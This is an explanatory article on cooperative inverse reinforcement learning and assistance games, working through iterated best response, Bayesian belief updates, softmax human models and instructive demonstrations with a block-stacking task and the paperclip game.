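# Iterated best response and equilibrium finding in games with hidden human preferences

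## The game and what counts as solving it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. Artificial intelligence researchers use these games to study how a machine can serve wishes that nobody has written down for it. What each player should do depends on what the other does. The robot has to infer what the person wants from her actions, and she may choose those actions with that inference in mind. Iterated best response is one method for finding strategies for both players. A designer fixes one player's strategy, computes the other's best reply, computes the best reply to that, and continues until the replies stop changing.

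*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The person goes first, and the robot watches her before it moves. She has one of two shapes in mind. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correctly placed block earns the pair one point, and a misplaced block loses them one.

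| Where the two blocks go | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 2 | 0 |
| One at the side, one on top | 0 | 2 |
| Both on top | −2 | 0 |

If she puts her block at the side, the robot can't identify the shape she wants from the block's position alone, because a side block belongs to both shapes. Whether the robot can learn anything from her move depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other shape.

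### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard form. They called it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game and wrote it as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the block task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | the arrangements of blocks |
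| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | side or top, for each |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of the next state, given the present one and both actions | a block stays where a player puts it |
| Θ | the possible values of the hidden preference parameter θ | wide, tall |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward that both players receive | the points in the table above |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the probability of each starting state and each θ | a stack of two; say 1/4 wide and 3/4 tall |
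| γ | a discount factor from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 0, since only one round counts |

Chance draws the starting state and θ from P₀. The human observes θ and the robot does not. At every step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and the game moves to the next state according to T. In the 2016 definition, the players choose simultaneously. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead let the human move first at each step, so that the robot can respond to her action immediately.

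Both players receive the reward, in the sense that it counts toward their scores, but the robot does not observe it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game so that the robot's choice can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. If the robot could see the rewards, it could often work out θ from them and would have less need to interpret the human's behavior.

A game has incomplete information when some player does not know the payoffs. Here, the robot does not know its own payoffs because they depend on θ. It does know the prior P₀, which assigns probabilities to the values of θ before anyone acts, so it can compare actions by averaging their payoffs over those values. The human also knows the prior, so she can calculate what the robot will believe after each action she might take, provided she knows how it interprets her actions.

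Both the prior and θ are modeling choices. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he would fit the prior to data for a product with many users, and would make the set of possible preferences as broad as he could for a worst-case analysis. A lopsided prior does limited harm because evidence can correct it, but a preference with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the human does. He also said that θ might stand for something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, which could well be constant but which she can hardly observe in full. Or it might stand for what she feels like today, which she knows but which will be different tomorrow. The definition assumes that she knows θ and that it stays fixed.

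### One round

Most worked examples shrink the game to a single exchange. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, set out the round in these steps:

1. The human observes θ and takes an action aᴴ.
2. The robot sees aᴴ, but not θ, and takes an action aᴿ.
3. Both receive the reward r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

They study what happens when the players repeat this round many times and θ may change between rounds. The same steps suffice for a single round with θ drawn from the prior. The block task and the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues both have this form. In the paperclip game, a person makes two items of office supplies and a robot then makes many more.

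A *strategy* is a complete rule for acting. In the one-shot form, the human's strategy πᴴ assigns an action to each θ, and the robot's strategy πᴿ assigns an action to each human action it might see. πᴿ must cover even actions the human never takes, because the human may be avoiding them due to how the robot would respond. In games with more steps, a strategy may also depend on everything the player has observed so far.

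If there are N possible values of θ, m human actions and k robot actions, then there are mᴺ human strategies and kᵐ robot strategies. In the block task, each player has 4 strategies, which makes 16 pairs, few enough to list by hand. If N, m and k are all 10, there are 10²⁰ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues identify this exponential growth as the computational part of the difficulty; the other part is coordination.

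### Beliefs, best responses and fixed points

The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the values of θ after it has seen the human act. It follows from the prior by Bayes' rule:

b(θ | aᴴ) = P₀(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | θ) / Σ P₀(θ′) · πᴴ(aᴴ | θ′)

where the sum runs over all values θ′ and πᴴ(aᴴ | θ) is the probability that a human with preference θ takes the action. The human's whole strategy enters this formula, including what she would have done under preferences she does not have. Take the block task with the prior at 1/4 for the wide shape, and let the robot see a block at the side. If her strategy is to play side for wide and top for tall, the robot's belief in the wide shape jumps to 1. If her strategy is to play side in either case, the belief stays at 1/4. The robot saw the same block both times.

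A strategy pair has a single value, the expected reward that both players share. For one round it is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = Σ P₀(θ) · r(πᴴ(θ), πᴿ(πᴴ(θ)); θ)

with the sum over θ. In longer games J is the expected sum of discounted rewards. The remaining definitions all refer to J.

A human strategy πᴴ is a *best response* to a fixed robot strategy πᴿ if J(πᴴ, πᴿ) ≥ J(π′, πᴿ) for every other human strategy π′. The robot's best response to a fixed πᴴ is defined in the same way. Ties are possible, so a strategy may have several best responses.

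A *fixed point*, or equilibrium, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. An *optimal pair* is one that achieves the maximum J.

Every optimal pair is a fixed point. If one player alone departs from an optimal pair, the result is another pair, which is also scored by J. No pair has a higher J than the optimal one, so the player gains nothing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this argument when they prove that their own method reaches an equilibrium. The argument needs the shared reward, since in a game with separate payoffs a player could gain by moving to a pair that is worse for the other.

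The converse is false, as the block task shows. Suppose the prior is still 1/4 wide and 3/4 tall, the person plays side whichever shape she wants, and the robot plays the opposite of whatever it sees (top after side, side after top). The pair completes the tall shape whenever she wants it and earns nothing when she wants the wide one, so J is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5.

This pair of strategies is a fixed point because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Whichever block she places, the robot's reply produces one side block and one top block. That earns 0 points when she wants the wide shape and 2 when she wants the tall one, so she gains nothing by switching moves. The robot can't improve either, because her block gives it no information about which shape she wants, and answering side with side would earn only 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 points on average.

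In a better pair of strategies, she plays side for wide and top for tall, and the robot always plays side. They then earn 2 under either preference, as much as they could earn if the robot knew the shape from the start. Neither player can reach this result from the poorer pair by changing only their own strategy.

### Why agreement about the goal is not enough

The two players share one reward and have no conflict, but each still has to know what the other will do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that a human action both earns reward directly and serves as the robot's only signal about θ. The players start with no shared way to interpret that signal. An action can earn a high reward but give the robot no useful information about θ, or the reverse.

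When actions serve mainly as messages, several codes usually work equally well. For example, a person who can move left or right before the robot acts could use left to mean tea and right to mean coffee, or the reverse. Either code works perfectly if both players use it. If they use different codes, she gets coffee every time she wants tea, even though neither player wants that. Hadfield-Menell said more generally on AXRP that when the way a person encodes her preferences doesn't match the way the robot decodes them, there is no limit to how badly the robot may perform.

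The problem is older than assistance games. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), Craig Boutilier surveyed games in which all players have the same utility function and discussed two routes to coordination: someone imposes a convention, or the players learn one. His later paper *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* pointed out that when decisions extend over time, players cannot determine the value of reaching a situation that requires coordination until they know whether they will coordinate there.

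### How the human became a player

Earlier models of assistance had no coordination problem because they had only one decision-maker. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an assistant that watches someone pursue a hidden goal, such as a dish she wants to cook or a folder she wants to open on her computer. Their hidden-goal model is also a tuple, ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩, but it includes the person's own policy, π, as part of the problem description, alongside the rules by which the world changes. The policy need not be optimal, and the assistant may have to learn it from experience. Fern and colleagues assume that the person is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. In tests on two game-like environments and a folder-navigation task, assistants built this way saved users considerable effort.

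With π given, only the assistant has a best response to compute. Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's reward function from her behavior. It normally makes a similar assumption, that she does the task as efficiently as she would if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that this rules out teaching. Someone who makes herself coffee as quickly as possible teaches the task poorly. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, though neither gets her coffee any sooner.

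CIRL makes the human's policy something to choose rather than part of the problem description. The human and the robot share the same reward, and a robot that understands her better gets more of it, so she has a reason to teach without any separate term for teaching. She may give up some reward on one action if the information increases the reward from the robot's later actions by more than she lost. In the block task, she can teach without giving up any reward. Someone who wants the tall shape needs one block in each place and can start with either, so she can rule out the wide shape by starting with the top one.

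*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes CIRL as the base case of assistance games, a wider class that can include several people or changing preferences. Many researchers now call the original two-player game an assistance game too.

### An optimal pair is not yet a solution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when both strategies are open to choice, computing an optimal pair reduces to a planning problem with a single decision-maker. They decline to call such a pair a solution to the game, and describe it as the best the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ. A robot working in someone's kitchen has not coordinated with that person beforehand. There may also be several optimal pairs, and the human's strategy from one can be worthless when combined with the robot's strategy from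 another, a problem they leave to future work.

They return to this problem in their conclusion. Computing both strategies centrally assumes that somebody can program both players, but nobody can program the human. They allow that the computed strategy might still help train people to be better teachers, but they ask for an account of how two independent actors arrive at strategies that are best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell was blunter on AXRP, putting the word "solution" in air quotes. He said the theory provides an evaluation of how well the pair does if the person plays one strategy and the robot another, and that the person's strategy is subject to her biology, training and upbringing.

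Iterated best response fits between these two ideas of a solution. It never searches over pairs, and each step asks only what one player should do about the other. It is still a calculation, though, which a designer can run from beginning to end before any real person has met the robot. The human strategies in it are hypotheses about her. The loop goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting strategy for the human, for instance the one that would serve her best if there were no robot.
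2. Compute the robot's best response. For each human action it might see, work out the belief that follows from her strategy, and pick the robot action with the highest expected reward under that belief.
3. Compute the human's best response to that robot strategy. For each θ, pick the action that earns most once the robot has replied to it.
4. Check whether the human strategy that went into step 2 does as well against the robot as the one that came out of step 3. If it does, stop: that human strategy and the robot's form a fixed point. If it does not, take the new human strategy back to step 2.

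Iterated best response can continue past the first round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from πᴱ, the strategy of an expert who acts as if no robot existed. They prove that in some games br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where br means "best response to". In those games, a robot that assumes its user is following πᴱ can give her a reason to follow a different strategy.

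## Computing each player's best response

Each iteration calculates a best response for each player, and both calculations are much smaller than a search over pairs of strategies. When the robot's strategy is fixed, the person's best action if she wants tea doesn't depend on what she would do if she wanted coffee, so the designer can calculate her action for each θ separately. Likewise, when the person's strategy is fixed, the designer can calculate the robot's best reply to each human action separately.

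In the earlier example with 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, computing the human's best response takes only 100 evaluations (ten actions under each of ten preferences), and computing the robot's takes 1,000 (ten replies to each of ten actions, averaged over ten preferences). Finding the best pair is much harder, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that computing the optimal equilibrium is intractable in general, even when the players have the same payoffs.

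### The robot's reply

The robot's calculation begins with Bayes' rule, in which the assumed human strategy supplies the likelihood (the probability of the observed action under each θ). Suppose the robot has watched actions a₁ to aₖ in states s₁ to sₖ, and her strategy depends only on θ and the current state. The likelihoods then multiply:

b(θ | a₁, …, aₖ) ∝ P₀(θ) · πᴴ(a₁ | s₁, θ) · … · πᴴ(aₖ | sₖ, θ)

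The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all θ makes the beliefs sum to 1. In the one-round game, the robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward:

πᴿ(aᴴ) = argmax over aᴿ of Σ b(θ | aᴴ) · r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

This is a best response because J is an average over the human actions the robot might see. Each reply affects only the term for the action it answers, so the robot maximizes J by maximizing each term separately.

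In the block task, a literal human (one who acts as if no robot were watching) puts her block at the side if she wants the wide shape, because it earns a point only there. If she wants the tall shape, either place earns a point, so we assume she chooses between them with equal probability. The prior is 1/4 for wide and 3/4 for tall. The probability that she wants the wide shape and plays side is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25, and the probability that she wants the tall shape and plays side is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. If the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is therefore 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. Answering with a side block earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average and answering with a top block earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot plays top. If it sees a block on top, it is certain that she wants the tall shape and plays side. Its best response to the literal human is therefore to play the opposite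 of what it sees.

The posterior is undefined after an action that the assumed human never takes, because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Any reply to such an action is compatible with a best response, since it never affects J. The designer still has to choose a reply, and the choice matters in the next step because it may encourage the human to take the unused action or discourage her from taking it.

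### When the robot can act on the average preference

Averaging the reward over all possible values of θ for every plan is slow when there are many values. Sometimes the robot can use the mean of its belief about θ instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for an apprenticeship version of the game, in which the human demonstrates during a learning phase and the robot acts alone during a deployment phase.

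The proof requires that the robot will learn nothing more about θ and that the reward is linear in θ, so that r(s; θ) = φ(s)·θ. Here φ(s) is a list of measurable features of the state, such as the number of paperclips made, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that the robot expects to collect if it follows the plan π.

1. For any θ, the value of the plan is V(π; θ) = μ(π)·θ. The totals μ(π) do not depend on θ, because θ does not affect how the world changes and the robot receives no further signal about it.
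2. Averaging over the belief gives E[V(π; θ)] = μ(π)·E[θ], which is V(π; θ̄), where θ̄ is the mean of the belief.
3. Every plan therefore has the same expected value as it would have if θ̄ were the true preference, and the best plan for θ̄ is the best plan overall.

This result extends one that Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for rewards that assign a number to each state. If T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under plan π, the state values are V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, which is linear in the reward vector R. The expected value of a plan is therefore its value under the mean reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the plan that is optimal for the mean reward minimizes Bayesian regret, which is how much less reward the robot gets, on average, than if it had known the reward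 function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the paperclip game. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the prior is uniform and the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. Once the robot sees her make two staples, its belief is uniform from 0 to 1/3, and it can act as if θ were the mean, 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for ninety paperclips.

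Both conditions matter. Suppose a thermostat's owner wants 18 degrees with probability 0.6 and 24 degrees with probability 0.4, and loses one point for each degree of error. She loses 2.88 points on average if the room is at her mean preference of 20.4 degrees, but only 2.4 if it is at 18. The reward is not linear in θ here, so the thermostat has to average the rewards rather than the preferences. The second condition fails if the thermostat can ask her what she wants before it sets the temperature. Planning for the average preference assigns no value to asking, because the answer is useful only if the thermostat can change its plan afterward.

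### Inverse reinforcement learning as a best response

When the human follows the expert strategy πᴱ, the robot has to work out which values of θ would have made her actions the best available, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning addresses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that in the apprenticeship game, the robot's best response to πᴱ is to form its belief about θ by inverse reinforcement learning while she demonstrates, then maximize reward under the mean θ.

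The result gives a common description of methods that researchers had developed separately. Each algorithm that infers rewards from behavior depends on an assumption about the person's strategy, and changing that assumption gives a different algorithm. If we assume the person never errs, her actions rule out every θ under which they would have been mistakes, but if we assume she sometimes errs, they only make some values of θ less likely.

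A demonstration rarely singles out one reward. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the expert keeps choosing an action that may lead to any of three of them. A high reward at any one of the three would explain her behavior, so they compute a probability distribution over reward functions and assume that she picks actions noisily:

P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a, R))

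Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterward, and α expresses how much the observer trusts her to choose well. Another assumption is that her policy does not change in response to earlier actions and observations, so the likelihoods of her actions can be multiplied. This makes her a literal human, meaning one who does not adjust her demonstration to what the robot has already understood.

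They also prove that an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell returns the most probable reward under a particular prior, provided that the expert is optimal and the observer knows her whole policy. The most probable reward can be far from the mean when several different rewards fit the evidence. An apprentice that acts on the most probable reward may therefore fall short of a best response, even when its assumption about the human is correct.

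Computing the belief takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood of an action under a candidate reward depends on Q*, and finding Q* means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir avoid solving this problem from scratch for every candidate by taking a random walk through the space of rewards and keeping the optimal policy for the current position. A small step usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so, and a few rounds of updates are enough to correct it. The average of the rewards visited approximates the mean that the robot needs. The method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than the Ng and Russell algorithm in tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and demonstrations from simulated learners.

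### Noisy choice and the parameter β

The formula that Ramachandran and Amir use for the expert is an example of a softmax response, also known as Boltzmann rationality. In the one-round game it is

πᴴ(aᴴ | θ) = exp(β · Q(aᴴ; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′; θ))

where the sum runs over all her actions a′ and Q(aᴴ; θ) is the value of an action to a person with preference θ. The parameter β plays the part of α above. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she favors the better actions more strongly, and in the limit she takes only the best, splitting her choices evenly where several tie.

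The formula describes a noisy literal human if Q is the value of an action with no robot present, and a noisy best response to the robot if Q includes what the robot will do next. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses Q in the second sense. Its method can compute the robot's plan for any human whose choice probabilities depend on such values, and the paper gives softmax as a popular example.

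The block task shows how β affects the robot's belief. This calculation counts only her own block, which earns 1 point if it is correct and −1 if it is not. If she wants the wide shape, she puts the block at the side with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). If she wants the tall shape, both places earn the same, so she puts it at the side with probability 1/2 for every β. The prior for wide is again 1/4.

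| β | Chance of a side block if she wants wide | Belief in wide after a side block | Belief in wide after a top block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| no noise (β → ∞) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

At β = 0 the belief stays at the prior, because a random action carries no information. As β rises, the same block moves the belief further from the prior. The belief in wide after a side block never passes 0.4, however large β is, because a literal human who wants the tall shape also starts at the side half the time. The robot's replies are the same in every row because the belief in wide never reaches 1/2. Any finite β also prevents division by zero in Bayes' rule, because it gives every action a nonzero probability under every θ.

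When β is large, a single mistake can greatly reduce the inferred odds of the player's true preference. Suppose she wants the wide shape but places her block on top by mistake. This divides the odds of the wide shape by about 4 at β = 1 and by about 200 at β = 3. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In its experiments with simulated feedback, assuming too high a β worsened the inferred rewards, while assuming too low a β did much less harm. A cautious designer would therefore err toward a lower β.

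The designer can't determine β from someone's choices alone. Halving β and doubling every value leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so a careful person with mild preferences looks the same as a careless person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that estimating β requires a calibration reward, which means watching the person choose in a task where the designer already knows what they want.

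One argument for softmax is that it requires few assumptions beyond how well the person does. Suppose the designer knows only that the person's average reward is ε below the best possible. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that, of all the choice rules consistent with this, softmax has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least else about the person. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a smaller ε means a larger β.

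The argument does not establish that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a person maximizes randomly disturbed values, and calls for richer accounts of human limitations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs, nevertheless describes softmax as the standard model and notes that researchers normally keep β fixed. It proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to be biased count for less.

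### The human's reply

To the human, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of what the robot does in reply:

Q(aᴴ; θ) = immediate reward of aᴴ under θ + value under θ of the robot's reply to aᴴ

For each θ, the human's best response is the action with the highest Q. The robot chooses its reply using its belief about θ, which may be wrong, but the human knows the true θ and scores the reply by it. An action that misleads the robot therefore lowers her score, even if the action scores well on its own.

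Suppose the two shapes in the block task are equally likely at the start. By the same arithmetic as before, the robot now assigns probability 2/3 to the wide shape after a side block, so it places another side block. It also places a side block after a top block. A literal human who wants the tall shape chooses between side and top with equal probability, because either place earns her a point. Once the robot's reply is counted, starting at the side earns her 1 point for her own block and loses 1 for the robot's, while starting on top earns her 2 because both blocks are correct. Her best response is therefore to start on top whenever she wants the tall shape. This also reveals to the robot which shape she wants.

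At the earlier prior of 1/4, the robot responds with the opposite block and the human has no reason to prefer either move, as in the worse of the two block-task equilibria. Whether her best response includes any teaching depends on the robot's strategy. The theorem that a round of best responses can change πᴱ concerns a different kind of teaching, in which she gives up some immediate reward to get a better response from the robot.

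The robot may also influence what the human does before she has taught it anything. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a robot that commits to a strategy first and lets the human see it. In their example, she is walking to a target in a maze and the robot decides which doors to unlock. She plans her route around the doors that are still locked, so the same preference produces different routes when different doors are open. A robot that ignores its influence on her route could mistake a detour around a locked door for a preference. They therefore use her softmax response to the robot's strategy as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

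### Why the exact calculation is expensive

In a single round, the designer can list the human's actions and the robot's reply to each. A longer demonstration is much harder to plan, because the value of the human's next move depends on what the robot will believe afterward, and that depends on everything she has shown it so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a planning problem in which each state combines the state of the world, the reward parameters θ, and the robot's current belief. Even with three reward weights, the belief is a distribution over a three-dimensional space, and each of her moves can change it.

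Trying every demonstration is impractical. A person steering a robot around a grid has four possible moves at each step, so there can be more than 10¹² different 20-step demonstrations. To score one exactly, the designer has to run the robot's inference on it, find the behavior that follows from the resulting belief, and measure the reward that behavior earns under the true θ.

### A rule for instructive demonstrations

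Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace this search with an approximation for rewards that are linear in θ. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already modeled an expert as maximizing a weighted sum of known features. For a given θ, such a reward depends only on a trajectory's *feature counts* (the total of each feature along it). Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore have the same value under every θ, so a robot that assumes the demonstrations are expert can do its job by matching the feature counts it observed.

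The human can exploit this. She works out the counts that the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and then chooses a trajectory τ whose own counts come close to them without giving up too much reward:

τᴴ = argmax over τ of φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature counts of her trajectory, and φ_θ is the list that the robot expects under θ. The first term is the reward she earns while demonstrating. The second is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two lists, weighted by η. When η is 0, she maximizes only the reward of the demonstration. As η grows, she gives up more of that reward to show the robot her preferences more clearly.

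For example, suppose she has ten steps to spend at two places, A and B. A step at A is worth 1, a step at B is worth 0.9, and travel takes no time. An expert who ignores the robot spends all ten steps at A. The robot assumes a noisy human, who with the same preferences and β = 2 at each step would spend about 5.5 steps at A and 4.5 at B on average.

| Steps at A and B | Reward | Squared distance from (5.5, 4.5) | Score with η = 0.1 |
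|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10.0 | 40.5 | 5.95 |
| 7 and 3 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 9.25 |
| 6 and 4 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 9.55 |
| 5 and 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.45 |

Under the rule, she spends six steps at A and four at B. She gives up 0.4 points, but the robot learns that B is nearly as good as A. If she had spent all ten steps at A, the robot would have inferred that B is much worse than it is.

The squared distance stands in for what the human cares about, the reward the robot will lose by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this loss too computationally demanding to calculate for each candidate demonstration. Two demonstrations at the same distance can lead the robot to estimates of very different quality, so the rule only approximates the best response.

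### The navigation experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in 2016 in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the steps. The robot then starts from a random square and must collect reward on its own. The reward of a square depends on its distance from a few centers, whose positions both players know. The hidden preference parameter θ gives each center a weight between −1 and 1, so some places are attractive and others are worth avoiding.

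The robot learned using the method from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which treats the demonstrator as noisily optimal, so trajectories that earn more reward are more probable. The human, also simulated, followed πᴱ in one condition. In the other, it followed the instructive rule, with η tuned in advance by cross-validation. Both conditions used the same 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features.

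They compared the demonstrations on three measures:

- The regret of the robot's policy, meaning the reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ.
- The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the trajectories that the estimated and the true θ make likely.
- The straight-line distance between the estimated and the true rewards, taken as vectors.

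The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. The measures correlated only weakly, so their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had been closely correlated. On the second and third measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the experimenters attribute to the smaller problem being easier to teach.

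One of their examples, a map with two areas of high reward, shows where the difference comes from. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, so the robot's estimate of the whole map is much more accurate. That helps when the robot later starts from a random square, which may be nearer to the less rewarding area.

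F values of this size rule out chance as an explanation, but they don't measure how much reward the robot gained. The comparison also favors the instructive program, because it used information about the kind of learner it faced to choose its demonstrations. The result is good evidence that the approximation captures some of the benefit of a true best response. The experiment included no people, so it can't establish that a person would find such demonstrations or want to give them.

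A follow-up experiment varied how much noise the robot expected in the demonstrations, which is set by a parameter λ that plays the same role as β. The instructive demonstrations had the lowest regret at an intermediate λ. At λ = 0, the robot treats her movements as random and learns nothing from them. At very high λ, it expects her to follow an optimal trajectory almost exactly, and many values of θ share the same optimal trajectory, so she cannot show which is hers. Between these extremes, the robot expects someone who likes two places to spend time at both, in proportions that depend on how much she likes each, and she can use those proportions to tell it what she wants.

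## A complete run in the paperclip game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the paperclip game to show that someone who knows a robot is learning from her has a reason to act differently. The game is small enough to work through iterated best response by hand from start to finish. As before, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch.

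She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It makes more items in total if it makes both kinds (100 instead of 90), so someone with only a slight preference is better off with 50 of each. The total reward for each combination is:

| She makes | Robot makes 90 paperclips | Robot makes 50 of each | Robot makes 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|
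| Two paperclips | 92θ | 50 + 2θ | 90 − 88θ |
| One of each | 1 + 90θ | 51 | 91 − 90θ |
| Two staples | 2 + 88θ | 52 − 2θ | 92 − 92θ |

For example, two paperclips followed by 90 staples earn 2θ + 90(1 − θ), which is 90 − 88θ.

The robot acts last and the reward is linear in θ, so the robot can choose its action using the mean of its belief, θ̄. Its expected reward is 90θ̄ for 90 paperclips, 90(1 − θ̄) for 90 staples, and 50 for 50 of each, whatever θ is. The robot's best reply is 90 paperclips if θ̄ is above 5/9, 90 staples if θ̄ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

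Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the run that starts from the literal human. The other two runs below and all the expected totals are new calculations that average the table's entries over θ.

### Starting from the literal human

The literal human makes whichever two items are worth most by themselves. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. At exactly 1/2, all three choices are worth 1 point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she makes one of each in that case.

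Next comes the robot's best response. If it sees two paperclips, its belief is uniform from 1/2 to 1, with a mean of 3/4. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5 points on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning it answers two staples with 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each. The expected total for this pair of strategies is

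J = ∫₀^(1/2) 92(1 − θ) dθ + ∫_(1/2)^1 92θ dθ = 34.5 + 34.5 = 69.00

The human now chooses her best response to the robot's replies. Making two paperclips earns 92θ, making one of each earns 51, and making two staples earns 92(1 − θ). Two paperclips are best when 92θ > 51, or θ > 51/92 (about 0.554). Two staples are best when θ < 41/92 (about 0.446). Between these thresholds, she does best by making one of each.

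Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more than paperclips. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02 points herself, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1 point herself, but the robot's 50 of each add 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 points from her own items but gains her 4.1 from the robot's.

The robot then recomputes its replies against the new human strategy. Two paperclips now come only from people with θ above 51/92, so the mean after two paperclips rises from 0.75 to about 0.78. The mean after one of each is still 1/2. Neither change moves a mean across 4/9 or 5/9, so the robot's replies stay the same, and so does the human's best response to them. The loop stops at a fixed point, with the value

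J = 2 × ∫_(51/92)^1 92θ dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

The improvement over 69.00 looks small because only people with θ between the two thresholds behave differently, and they make up about 11 percent of the prior. Their average gain is 2.5 points, and someone with θ = 1/2 gains 5.

If the robot knew θ from the start, the expected total would be 69.28, with 1.50 from her two items and 67.78 from the robot's batch. The fixed point therefore closes about 98 percent of the gap between the starting pair and the full-information value. The robot can't infer θ exactly from her choice among three options, but it has only three replies, so it needs to know little more than whether θ is high, low or near the middle. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small amount she gives up whenever she makes one of each.

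### The theorem this run proves

This run proves Theorem 3 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ in some games, where πᴱ is the literal human's strategy. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives both decision rules. The literal human makes one paperclip and one staple only at θ = 1/2, while her best response to the robot is to do so for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92.

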